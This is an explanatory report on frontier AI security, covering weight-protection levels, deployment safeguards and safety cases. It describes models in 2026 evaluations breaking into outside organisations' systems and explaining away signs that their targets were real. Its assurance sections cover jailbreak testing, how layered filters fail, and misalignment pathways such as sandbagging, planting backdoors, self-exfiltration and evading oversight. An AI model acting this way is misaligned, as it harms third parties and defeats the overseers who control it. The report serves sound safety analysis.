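RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed mainly about details of SL3. They disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. SL4 and SL5 are therefore more informative about the attacker than about which controls would be enough. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

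Later work has tried to work out how to reach the higher security levels. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their March 2026 draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from frontier developers. They propose a network with no outside connections, containing even more isolated "weight enclaves" for the machines that handle the weights directly. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, staffing and facilities. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a smaller step, from SL3 to SL4, by lengthening the time needed to copy the weights covertly from minutes or hours to days or years.

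RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the approach to research ideas and techniques, and sets out five separate levels for them. Ideas and techniques are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a brief conversation can reveal some of them.

### The levels that developers aim for

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments on weight security in 11 of 12 company policies. However, companies rarely state where they fall on RAND's scale. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, describes its protections but doesn't name a level or the attackers they should stop.

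Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It covers state-sponsored hackers only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. This range of attackers is close to SL3. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, Anthropic still aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". But it says it cannot promise a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers, who will adapt.

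The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that, according to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report this way, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. The evidence is second-hand, but it fits what Anthropic has published, since Anthropic never promised that ASL-3 would protect against a determined state. If the reviews are right, both companies can probably keep out most criminals but cannot rely on keeping out a government.

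### Why a security level is hard to verify

A security level is a useful control indicator because it specifies an attacker. A risk model also needs to specify who might steal the AI model, so a developer can match the security level to the risk model. Security levels also let outsiders compare companies with different technical arrangements.

But a company's security level cannot be measured directly. A reviewer can confirm that the company has the controls on RAND's list, but RAND warns that the list is neither a complete standard nor a test of compliance. Attackers also improve. A criminal group that gains access to an AI model that is good at hacking may get past defences that once stopped it, even if the company's systems have not changed. Stelling and colleagues criticise Anthropic for not stating a quantitative threshold that its containment must meet. A threshold would make the commitment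 clearer, but someone would still have to estimate how a state's best hackers would fare against the company.

The lack of confirmed public thefts is poor evidence that model weights are secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing models from Meta and Mistral. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

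A record with no known thefts is weak evidence of good security. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with weak security has a 20% chance per year of losing its weights, that one with strong security has a 1% chance, and that only one theft in ten becomes public. The weak company then has a 98% chance of getting through a year without a known theft, and the strong one has a 99.9% chance. Five years without a known theft are only about 1.1 times as likely at the strong company as at the weak one. Tests in which a skilled team tries to steal the weights are more informative, particularly when the team succeeds. If it fails, the company learns that this team could not get in within the time it had.

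Security teams also have good reason to keep the details secret. Anthropic omits some details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but shares the full version with its full-time employees, board and oversight trust.

### Confining a model that acts by itself

Weight security is designed to counter threats from people, but an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use tools, may itself do something nobody authorised. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intend, as a kind of insider threat, since it might sabotage research or copy itself out. Many defences, such as blocking a computing cluster's outgoing traffic by default, hinder both thieves and misaligned models. Thiergart and colleagues' draft does not yet include any measures specific to misaligned models.

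The basic tool is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the model can work without reaching anything else. Developers need sandboxes in testing, in training, where a model may try millions of actions to see which earn a reward, and in everyday internal use, where agents write and run much of the code. Even a test environment that holds no sensitive data can endanger people outside the company if it has a working internet connection, because a model that is good at hacking can attack their systems from it.

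Models are especially hard to confine during tests of hacking ability. To measure everything a model can do, testers switch off the filters and monitoring that customers would encounter, so the sandbox has to contain the model without them. The tests also reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and testers run them thousands of times, so even a rare confinement failure is likely to happen eventually.

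### The evaluation incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that models under test had taken unauthorised actions on real systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models had been in a test environment that was supposed to be sealed.

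Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The tests ran in environments belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments were connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models that they were not. The earliest incident dated from April, but nobody noticed it until late July. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

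On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so isolation was not the intended safeguard.

Anthropic's organisational failures were fairly ordinary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests ended. Anthropic overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, during a major security drive. Since April, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold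 model weights.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By the end of August, it described them as both, because the models had explained away signs that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better sandboxes would reduce the damage from such behaviour but would not correct it.

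Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and built a classifier, an automated filter that monitors for attempts to leave a test environment. If it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A check of recent internal evaluations found more configuration errors, so the problem was evidently not limited to one partner, though none of these errors had led to the compromise of an outside system.

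Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of rules. By default they may not connect the test environment to the internet, and they should verify that it is disconnected before every evaluation. They should also make sure that each task has a solution, since an agent given an impossible task tends to look for other routes. The instructions should tell a model not to use the internet instead of asserting that it has no access, because a false assertion can lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. A monitor should follow the model throughout and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

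OpenAI also suspended some work, as the previous section described. Maundrill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that the company introduced stricter sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing. Its new monitoring system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. That may be soon enough to limit an attack in progress, but a fast agent can do a lot in half an hour, so prevention still depends mainly on isolation.

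OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to METR for an independent review. When Anthropic resumed external testing, OpenAI had already published METR's review of its incident, while Anthropic was still planning one, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

### The limits of containment

A developer can correct a faulty filter the same day, but it cannot recall a model's weights once they are out. A stolen model and every copy of it keep working for whoever has them. Containment therefore has to be in place before a model becomes dangerous, when the case for spending money on it is weakest. A company that deliberately publishes a model's weights gives up this protection for that model, so guarding its own copies no longer serves any purpose.

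Strong security also slows research. RAND expects SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels. Under the draft SL5 standard, large transfers out of an enclave have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Anthropic said in May 2026 that after early discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much work such networks would require, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not focus on the corresponding physical security.

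Some measures take years however much a company spends. Secure buildings need planning and construction, and chipmakers must design protective features into their hardware long before it goes on sale. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including in AI itself, as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues name a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use for SL5, which they hope to make available in 2028 or 2029. If both timelines hold, the models that most need this protection will exist for a year or more without it.

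The trade-off may ease for models of that kind. Thiergart and colleagues expect the models' economic value to come increasingly from research inside the company and less from sales to customers, and a model with no customers does not need an internet connection. A model on sale to the public can't be fully isolated. RAND's SL5 benchmark makes an exception for weights in production use and calls for new hardware to protect them.

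Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that the new model picks up some of the original's abilities. It bypasses the defences around the weights because it requires only ordinary access to the product. The person doing it has no obligation to train the copy to refuse dangerous requests. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attacks and suggests limiting how many queries a customer can make with the same credentials, though someone with many accounts can spread the queries out. Because of the risk of distillation, Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets that need protection. But a developer that sells access to a model is selling its outputs, so even perfect security around the weights would not stop a customer from training another model on those outputs.

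## Deployment safeguards: preventing misuse of a model in service

Deployment safeguards have to stop customers from using the ordinary product to plan crimes, without blocking the far larger number of people who ask similar questions for legitimate reasons. No single safeguard does this reliably, so developers combine several.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by Isabella Duan and colleagues, covers misuse by non-state actors, particularly in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It groups five practices into three levels. Filtering the training data and training the model further afterwards are model-level practices, while monitoring and access control apply to the product. Evaluation before release is a governance practice because the results inform whether a developer releases the model, on what conditions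 and with which safeguards. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes similar measures for the model and the product. It also covers how developers can help governments and others defend against AI-enabled threats.

### Training data and refusals

Suppose a customer asks Osprey, the hypothetical hacking model, to write a working attack on a hospital's patient-records software. The same request, word for word, could come from a criminal who wants a ransom or a security tester the hospital has hired.

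The developer applies the first safeguard while assembling the training data, months before a user sends a request. A filter checks each document and keeps or drops it. The filter may look for keywords, or it may be a classifier trained to detect subtler signs of dangerous content. If the filter works, the model never learns the dangerous material and so cannot reveal it.

Filtering training data withholds knowledge from every user, including those who could prove good intentions. According to the Frontier Model Forum's report, data on pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines as well as weapons, and removing all such content would severely degrade the model for science, medicine and security. Filtering can also fail because a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless documents, or because a user supplies the missing material in the conversation. The problem is worse for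 Osprey, because a model that learns to write good software also learns a lot about how software breaks, even if a filter removes published attacks.

More precise filters would remove less useful material from the training data. Research that *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarised in January 2026 found that filtering individual tokens works better than dropping whole documents. But as Clifford points out in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a developer can only filter data before training. Unlearning would avoid this limit because it tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. So far, according to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), many unlearning methods hide the knowledge without removing it. A little further training can bring it back.

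Refusal training is the next layer. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and good refusals, then rewards it for responses that human raters prefer or that another AI system judges to fit written principles. Osprey then answers the hospital request in full, answers part of it or declines.

A drawback of refusal training is over-refusal, in which a model turns down legitimate requests such as medical questions. The training changes what the model tends to do but doesn't remove its ability to do harmful tasks, so a user who rephrases a request, splits it into steps or changes its context may still get an answer. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo much of the effect. A developer that lets customers fine-tune its models therefore also needs to screen their training data, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests comparing the model's behaviour before and after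 fine-tuning.

### Filters on requests and answers

If Osprey does not refuse, a separate filter may still block the exchange. The filter scores how likely the customer's message, the model's answer or both are to be harmful. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system can withhold the answer, change it, end the session or send the case to a person. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic described a filter that updates its score as the model produces each token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

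There are three common designs. A developer can instruct an ordinary language model to judge the text, which is easy to set up but expensive to run on every message. It can train a dedicated classifier, which takes more work at first but runs faster and more cheaply. Or it can use a linear probe, a very simple classifier that detects patterns in the model's internal activations while it writes. Probes add almost no delay and might catch problems that the text doesn't show, but they generally need retraining for each new model and may miss unfamiliar cases. Combining probes with classifiers can greatly cut costs and can also reduce errors, according to January 2026 research in *AI Safety at the Frontier*.

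Filters delay responses to legitimate users and wrongly block some answers. Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. A better filter reduces this trade-off but does not eliminate it. Filters are weakest when a harmful project consists of parts that look harmless. If a criminal spreads the work for a cyberattack on a hospital over twenty questions and three accounts, each exchange may look like ordinary programming.

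### Monitoring, identity checks and suspension

Account-level monitoring is meant to find such patterns. It uses records of many conversations, sometimes across several accounts, and leads to a warning or an investigation. No customer is waiting for the result, so the analysis can be slower and more careful. Anthropic's 2024 plan had a small, cheap model scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. People can then judge the ambiguous cases, but human review is slow and requires someone to read customers' private conversations.

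Monitoring often detects misuse too late to stop the first harmful answer. It also fails when records are missing or the attacker's accounts have no visible connection to each other. In its roadmap, Anthropic says it has already seen sophisticated, coordinated attempts to use its systems for espionage, and that stopping them can require investigating patterns across many users. It aims to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate effectively with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

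Identity checks use information from outside the conversation. The developer asks who the customer is, whom they work for and what they want to do, then decides which version of the model they may use. Under tiered access, the general public gets the standard safeguards, while a verified hospital tester might get a version of Osprey that refuses less. A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a few partners under strict monitoring and then more widely as it learns how people use the model. The checks take customers' time and reduce their privacy. They fail if someone uses false documents, takes over a verified account, or passes honestly and later misuses the access.

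The last step is to respond to the user. Depending on how serious the case is, the developer may end the session, suspend the account or refer the matter to the police. It can also use the attempt to retrain its filters against others who try the same thing. Suspending an account by mistake can interrupt the work of a whole organisation. Suspension works better alongside identity checks, partly because a criminal who is suspended may simply open another account.

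### Measuring how strong the safeguards are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks which metrics developers should use for safeguards and what thresholds on those metrics correspond to a given level of risk. Four measures are useful, but each is incomplete.

The simplest measure of a safeguard is the share of attacks it stops. Testers send a set of harmful requests, disguised in various ways, and count how many succeed. The result depends heavily on which requests they choose, and it can hide the effect of repeated attempts. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each try has an independent chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. If monitoring allows the developer to reliably suspend people after five blocked attempts, that chance falls to about 5% with the same filter.

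A second measure is the effort an expert needs for each successful jailbreak. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes how a developer could estimate this effort with hired attackers and use it to model how much the safeguards reduce misuse. Effort matters because many attackers will give up if a jailbreak takes weeks. A high estimate is less reassuring when the first person to succeed can share the method, because everyone after that needs almost no effort.

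Test results also depend on how many people try to break the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes Anthropic classifiers that were tested for thousands of hours without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden questions. Anthropic then ran a public demonstration for a week. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 researchers took part in over 300,000 chats. Four teams earned a total of $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks. The earlier testing was evidence that the classifiers were strong, but it could not show that no universal jailbreak existed.

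False refusals need to be measured separately, because a filter that blocks everything would score perfectly on the other two measures. Even a low false refusal rate matters when misuse is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that Osprey receives 10 million legitimate security requests and 1,000 harmful ones a year, and that a filter blocks 1% of the legitimate requests and 90% of the harmful ones. It then blocks about 100,000 legitimate requests and 900 harmful ones, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests is misuse. Reviewing every blocked request by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 8,400 hours.

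The fourth measure is how long it takes to detect and repair a failure. In the earlier example, a published jailbreak that worked for a month raised Osprey's yearly risk from 1% to more than 2.5%. If the developer found and fixed it within a day, the risk would rise only to about 1.05%. When a safeguard will sometimes fail, repairing it quickly can reduce risk more than slightly improving its average performance.

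*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers should report tests both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what an attacker could gain by getting past every layer, and provide a baseline for measuring how much the layers help. They are also the only way to tell whether a model with safeguards gives no dangerous answers because the safeguards are strong or because the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

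Outsiders often lack the figures needed to compare companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about safeguards and monitoring. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier assessment of four companies' biological safeguards, judged the evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic to be decent but incomplete as an argument. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its filters.

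### When layers multiply protection

A common argument for layering safeguards is that an attacker must get past all of them, so their failure rates are multiplied together. If refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers each miss 10% of harmful attempts, and their failures are independent, then 0.1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

But all three safeguards judge language, so a good disguise may fool them all. Suppose one attempt in ten comes from someone skilled at disguising requests. Each safeguard misses 82% of those attempts and 2% of the rest. The average miss rate for each safeguard is unchanged:

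0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 2% = 10%

The share that gets past all three is now very different:

0.1 × 0.82³ + 0.9 × 0.02³ ≈ 5.5%

| Number of safeguards | Share that gets through if failures are independent | Share that gets through if skilled attackers tend to beat them all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 6.8% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.5% |

Testing each safeguard alone would give the same results in both cases. But on the earlier assumptions about Osprey, with 1,000 attempts a year, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.02% in the first case and 1.1%, which is over the developer's limit, in the second.

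Adding a safeguard that fails for different reasons helps more. If the developer replaced the third safeguard with an identity check that missed 10% of attackers regardless of how well they disguise requests, about 0.7% of attempts would get through. The failures would not be completely independent, since a skilled criminal may also be good at obtaining false documents. Errors against honest customers tend to add up, so three layers that each wrongly block a different 1% of legitimate requests block almost 3% in total.

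A developer therefore has to attack the whole system as well as its parts. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing individual controls to locate specific weaknesses and testing them together to find problems that appear only in combination. It also reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that the results are conservative. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, for example, describes how the company let government testers see its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks.

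### Anthropic's comparison of automated and human testers

Anthropic has long run a bug bounty programme, with hundreds of participants, that pays outsiders for finding ways past its filters. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined. The company expected that it might one day face attackers too sophisticated for a bounty programme to imitate, including states with large teams.

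Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's completed and revised safety goals, reports how an automated system built by Anthropic compared with the bounties the company had run on its biological-weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September 2026. Anthropic paired each of eight questions from the bounties with each of three generations of classifiers from the live product. The system did better than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks to months. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

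This is strong evidence that automated testing can outdo a public bounty on this kind of task, because the margin is large and the comparison is with the best submission, which is harder to beat than the average one. The evidence is narrower than 24 separate trials would provide, because the same eight questions are repeated for each generation of classifiers. Anthropic also designed the test and judged the result itself. The original goal included chemical weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones.

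The figures measure how good the system is at finding weaknesses, not how secure the classifiers are. Anthropic could now test a new filter in two days and fix problems before release, which should make its products safer. But the result also makes human expert hours per success a less reliable measure of a filter's security. If an outside attacker could build a similar system, a filter that would take a person months to break might last only a couple of days. The attacker would face obstacles that an internal team can avoid, such as suspended accounts and query limits. These obstacles become more important as jailbreaks become easier to find.

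### Scientists, security defenders and vetted access

The hospital's security tester has good reason to object if Osprey refuses to help, because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do and a refusal leaves the flaw in place. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that restrictions on harmful uses can slow the development of defensive tools. Biologists face the same problem, because a model that can troubleshoot a dangerous experiment can often troubleshoot a useful one.

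A better filter cannot fully solve this, because the text may not show whether the user is the tester or the criminal. Either can claim to work for the hospital. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* therefore argues for verified access, in which the developer checks facts about the user that the user cannot simply assert in a prompt, and uses them to decide which requests to answer.

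Anthropic already exempts certain trusted users from its classifiers. In 2024, it planned to assess how trustworthy a partner is and how beneficial the intended use would be, so that the vetting would make up for the weaker filters. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for wider know-your-customer checks in proportion to the risk.

A case from September 2026 shows the limits of verification. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily, without any legal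 safeguards against such use.

An identity check might well have confirmed that these people were scientists, but it would not have shown what their research was for. Vetting has to be competent and cover the project and the institution as well as the person, and somebody has to keep checking afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found outside vendors had screened many of its contractors poorly while its biological filters were off for them.

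Vetted access is still the best available answer to the grievance, because without it a developer must either refuse the hospital's tester or help the criminal. It works best for people at established institutions with a clear need. Independent researchers and small security firms will find it harder to prove they qualify, and a developer that wants to treat them fairly will have to pay for slower, individual reviews.

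### Customer privacy and monitoring

Monitoring relies on records that many businesses do not want an AI company to keep. Under zero data retention, the developer analyses prompts and answers as they pass through and then discards them. Anthropic offers many customers this arrangement but says that extending it to everyone would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse. An automatic filter can still block a single answer, but the developer cannot go back over earlier messages when a pattern becomes clear only after many of them.

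When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' retention of all traffic on those models to defend against misuse, including new and complex cyberattacks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. After business customers objected, the company announced a replacement on 1 September, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The records now stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys, but automated systems can still check them for misuse. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

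The arrangement answers the privacy objection fairly well, but it moves some of the responsibility to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that warnings go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. If an employee misuses the model or a thief takes over an account, the customer's security team may be well placed to act, provided it has the staff to follow up the warnings. If the organisation itself is misusing the model, the warnings go to the people responsible. One customer's team also cannot recognise an attack spread across several organisations.

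CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic planned to phase in the replacement system from the autumn and to let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention in the meantime. For those customers, the company gave up the records before the replacement was ready, even though it said it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse.

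### Models with open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can bypass most of these layers, just as someone who stole them could. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* states that this makes misuse harder to prevent and to trace.

Refusal training and data filtering are both built into the model, but refusal training is easier to undo. Data filtering should last longer because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, not just change the model's behaviour. Companies can also publish separate filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, for others to use. Honest businesses can add these to their own products as an extra layer of protection, but criminals will leave them out.

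Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and a security researcher can study an attack without a company's permission. Publishing the weights of a model with no dangerous abilities adds little severe risk. Publication is much harder to justify for a model like Osprey, because it cannot be undone. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in regulation.

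If nobody can control how people use a model, protection has to come from measures elsewhere in society. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) stresses such measures as a complement to technical safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and health authorities can test wastewater for early signs of an outbreak. Hospitals can fix their software faster with AI tools that find flaws. These measures work whichever model an attacker used, including one whose developer had no safeguards.

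## Assurance processes: evidence that a dangerous model will not cause harm

Containment limits who can reach a model, and deployment safeguards limit what customers can get from it. A developer can have both and still not know whether the model will abuse the access it needs for its work. In the earlier example, the hypothetical hacking model Osprey was working for the developer's own engineers when it broke into a system nobody had asked it to touch. To be confident that this won't happen, the developer needs evidence about what the model tends to do, which is harder to get than evidence about what it can do.

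### When capability tests stop being enough

Capability tests can clear an early version of Osprey by showing that it lacks the skill to break into anything. Once a later version has that skill, repeating the tests won't show whether it would attack a hospital. Campos and colleagues introduce assurance processes for models at this stage. When they wrote in early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a process that provided high assurance for large language models, though some researchers were working towards low levels.

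A developer may not notice exactly when it passes the turning point, because tests stop being informative once a model does well on nearly all of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured gains in ability.

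Developers have started to write down the missing arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for the "affirmative case" about misalignment that the company's safety policy commits it to make for more capable models. It concluded that the models in service that summer posed a very low but not fully negligible risk. Anthropic published a broader risk report in February 2026. An April update on a model called Mythos Preview rated the risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models, and another risk report followed in August.

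Outsiders can now read and dispute these arguments, which was hardly possible in early 2025, but high assurance is still missing. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic conceded in April that its evaluation processes met a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

### How a safety case is built

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a particular context of use, so a case for using Osprey inside the company would not justify selling it to the public. The table uses invented figures to show how a developer might build a case for internal use.

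| Part | Purpose | Example for Osprey |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the developer wants to establish, and in what setting | During internal coding work, the chance that Osprey breaks into an outside system is below 0.1% per year |
| Argument | Connects the evidence to the claim | Osprey rarely attempts break-ins, and the sandbox stops nearly all attempts |
| Evidence | Supports each step of the argument | 1,000 test tasks without an attempt; a month of attacks on the sandbox by hired experts |
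| Assumptions | State what the developer takes for granted | Osprey behaves in tests as it does at work |
| Overturning conditions | Say which findings would make the case invalid | An attempt during real work, a new hole in the sandbox, or further training of the model |

Writing the case out makes it possible to check whether the evidence is strong enough. If Osprey attempted a break-in on 0.3% of tasks, 1,000 tests would still have a 5% chance of showing no attempts. The clean result is therefore good evidence only against rates above about 0.3%. At 10,000 tasks a day, that rate would mean 30 attempts a day, or about 11,000 a year. To keep the yearly chance of a break-in below 0.1%, the sandbox would have to stop all but about one attempt in 11 million.

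A month of attacks by experts cannot show that a sandbox is this reliable. The developer would have to weaken the claim, restrict what Osprey does or find another kind of evidence. Without the written case, a manager who saw 1,000 clean tests and a sandbox that survived a month of attacks might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the risk was tiny.

The overturning conditions also limit how long the case remains valid. If the developer retrains Osprey, some of the old evidence may no longer apply to the new model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share such cases, and consider using them to assess compliance with future regulation.

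### Inability, control and trustworthiness

The simplest argument for safety is inability, meaning that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. Capability evaluations supply the evidence, and the developer does not need to know anything about the model's tendencies. But the tests have to draw out the model's full ability, so the argument fails if the model deliberately does badly on them. A narrower version of the argument can still hold after the turning point. For example, Osprey may be able to attack a hospital but unable to do so without its developer noticing.

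In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm and assumes, as a precaution, that it would try. The developer must then show that the safeguards around the model would stop it or keep the damage small. Testers act as a hostile model and measure how often the safeguards hold. This avoids difficult questions about what the model is inclined to do, but the testers must be at least as resourceful as the model, which becomes harder to guarantee as models improve.

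A developer can also argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning it would not cause the harm even if it had the chance. The evidence may include how the model behaves in tests and in real use, how the developer trained it, and studies of its internal workings. This may be the only argument left for a model too capable to confine. It is also the hardest to support, because a model that has behaved well so far may still behave badly in a situation nobody has tested.

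### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines all three. Its section on misalignment focuses on the company's two most capable models as of 15 July: Mythos 5 and Model 2, which Anthropic used only internally. It considers the danger that a model with broad access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later.

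Anthropic examines eight pathways to such harm. A model could quietly hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it. It could help future misaligned models by planting backdoors in code or corrupting their training data. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside the company without authorisation. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

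The argument has eight claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. This is an inability argument, and most of the other claims depend on it because Anthropic repeatedly treats not having seen severe misbehaviour as evidence that there is none. That makes sense only if Anthropic would have noticed the misbehaviour.

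The next five claims cover three kinds of misalignment: known misalignment, possible unknown misalignment that is pervasive (affecting the model's behaviour across many situations) and possible unknown misalignment that is context-dependent (appearing only in particular situations). For each kind, the risk depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

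| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Expected harm before mitigation | Would mitigation work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate estimate | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Included in the next column | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

For Claim 2, Anthropic relies on the misbehavior it has observed in the models. It considers the known examples concerning but not catastrophic, and attributes them to models trying too hard to complete a task. It admits that deliberate underperformance is hard to detect. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5, one of the two models the claim covers, so the claim was made without that evidence.

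Claim 3 has four lines of support:

- Anthropic trained earlier models in similar ways and did not find severe, pervasive misalignment in them.
- When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see. Anthropic doubts that ordinary training would produce anything as extreme.
- It considers it unlikely that a model would misbehave widely in use without showing similar behaviour in training.
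- Its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of each model's behaviour, gave many opportunities to find such a problem and did not find one.

Anthropic concludes that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" based on the first and last lines of evidence, "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, and "very unlikely" based on all four together. Combining them this way is reasonable if the four lines could fail independently, but a model with strong covert abilities could undermine several at once.

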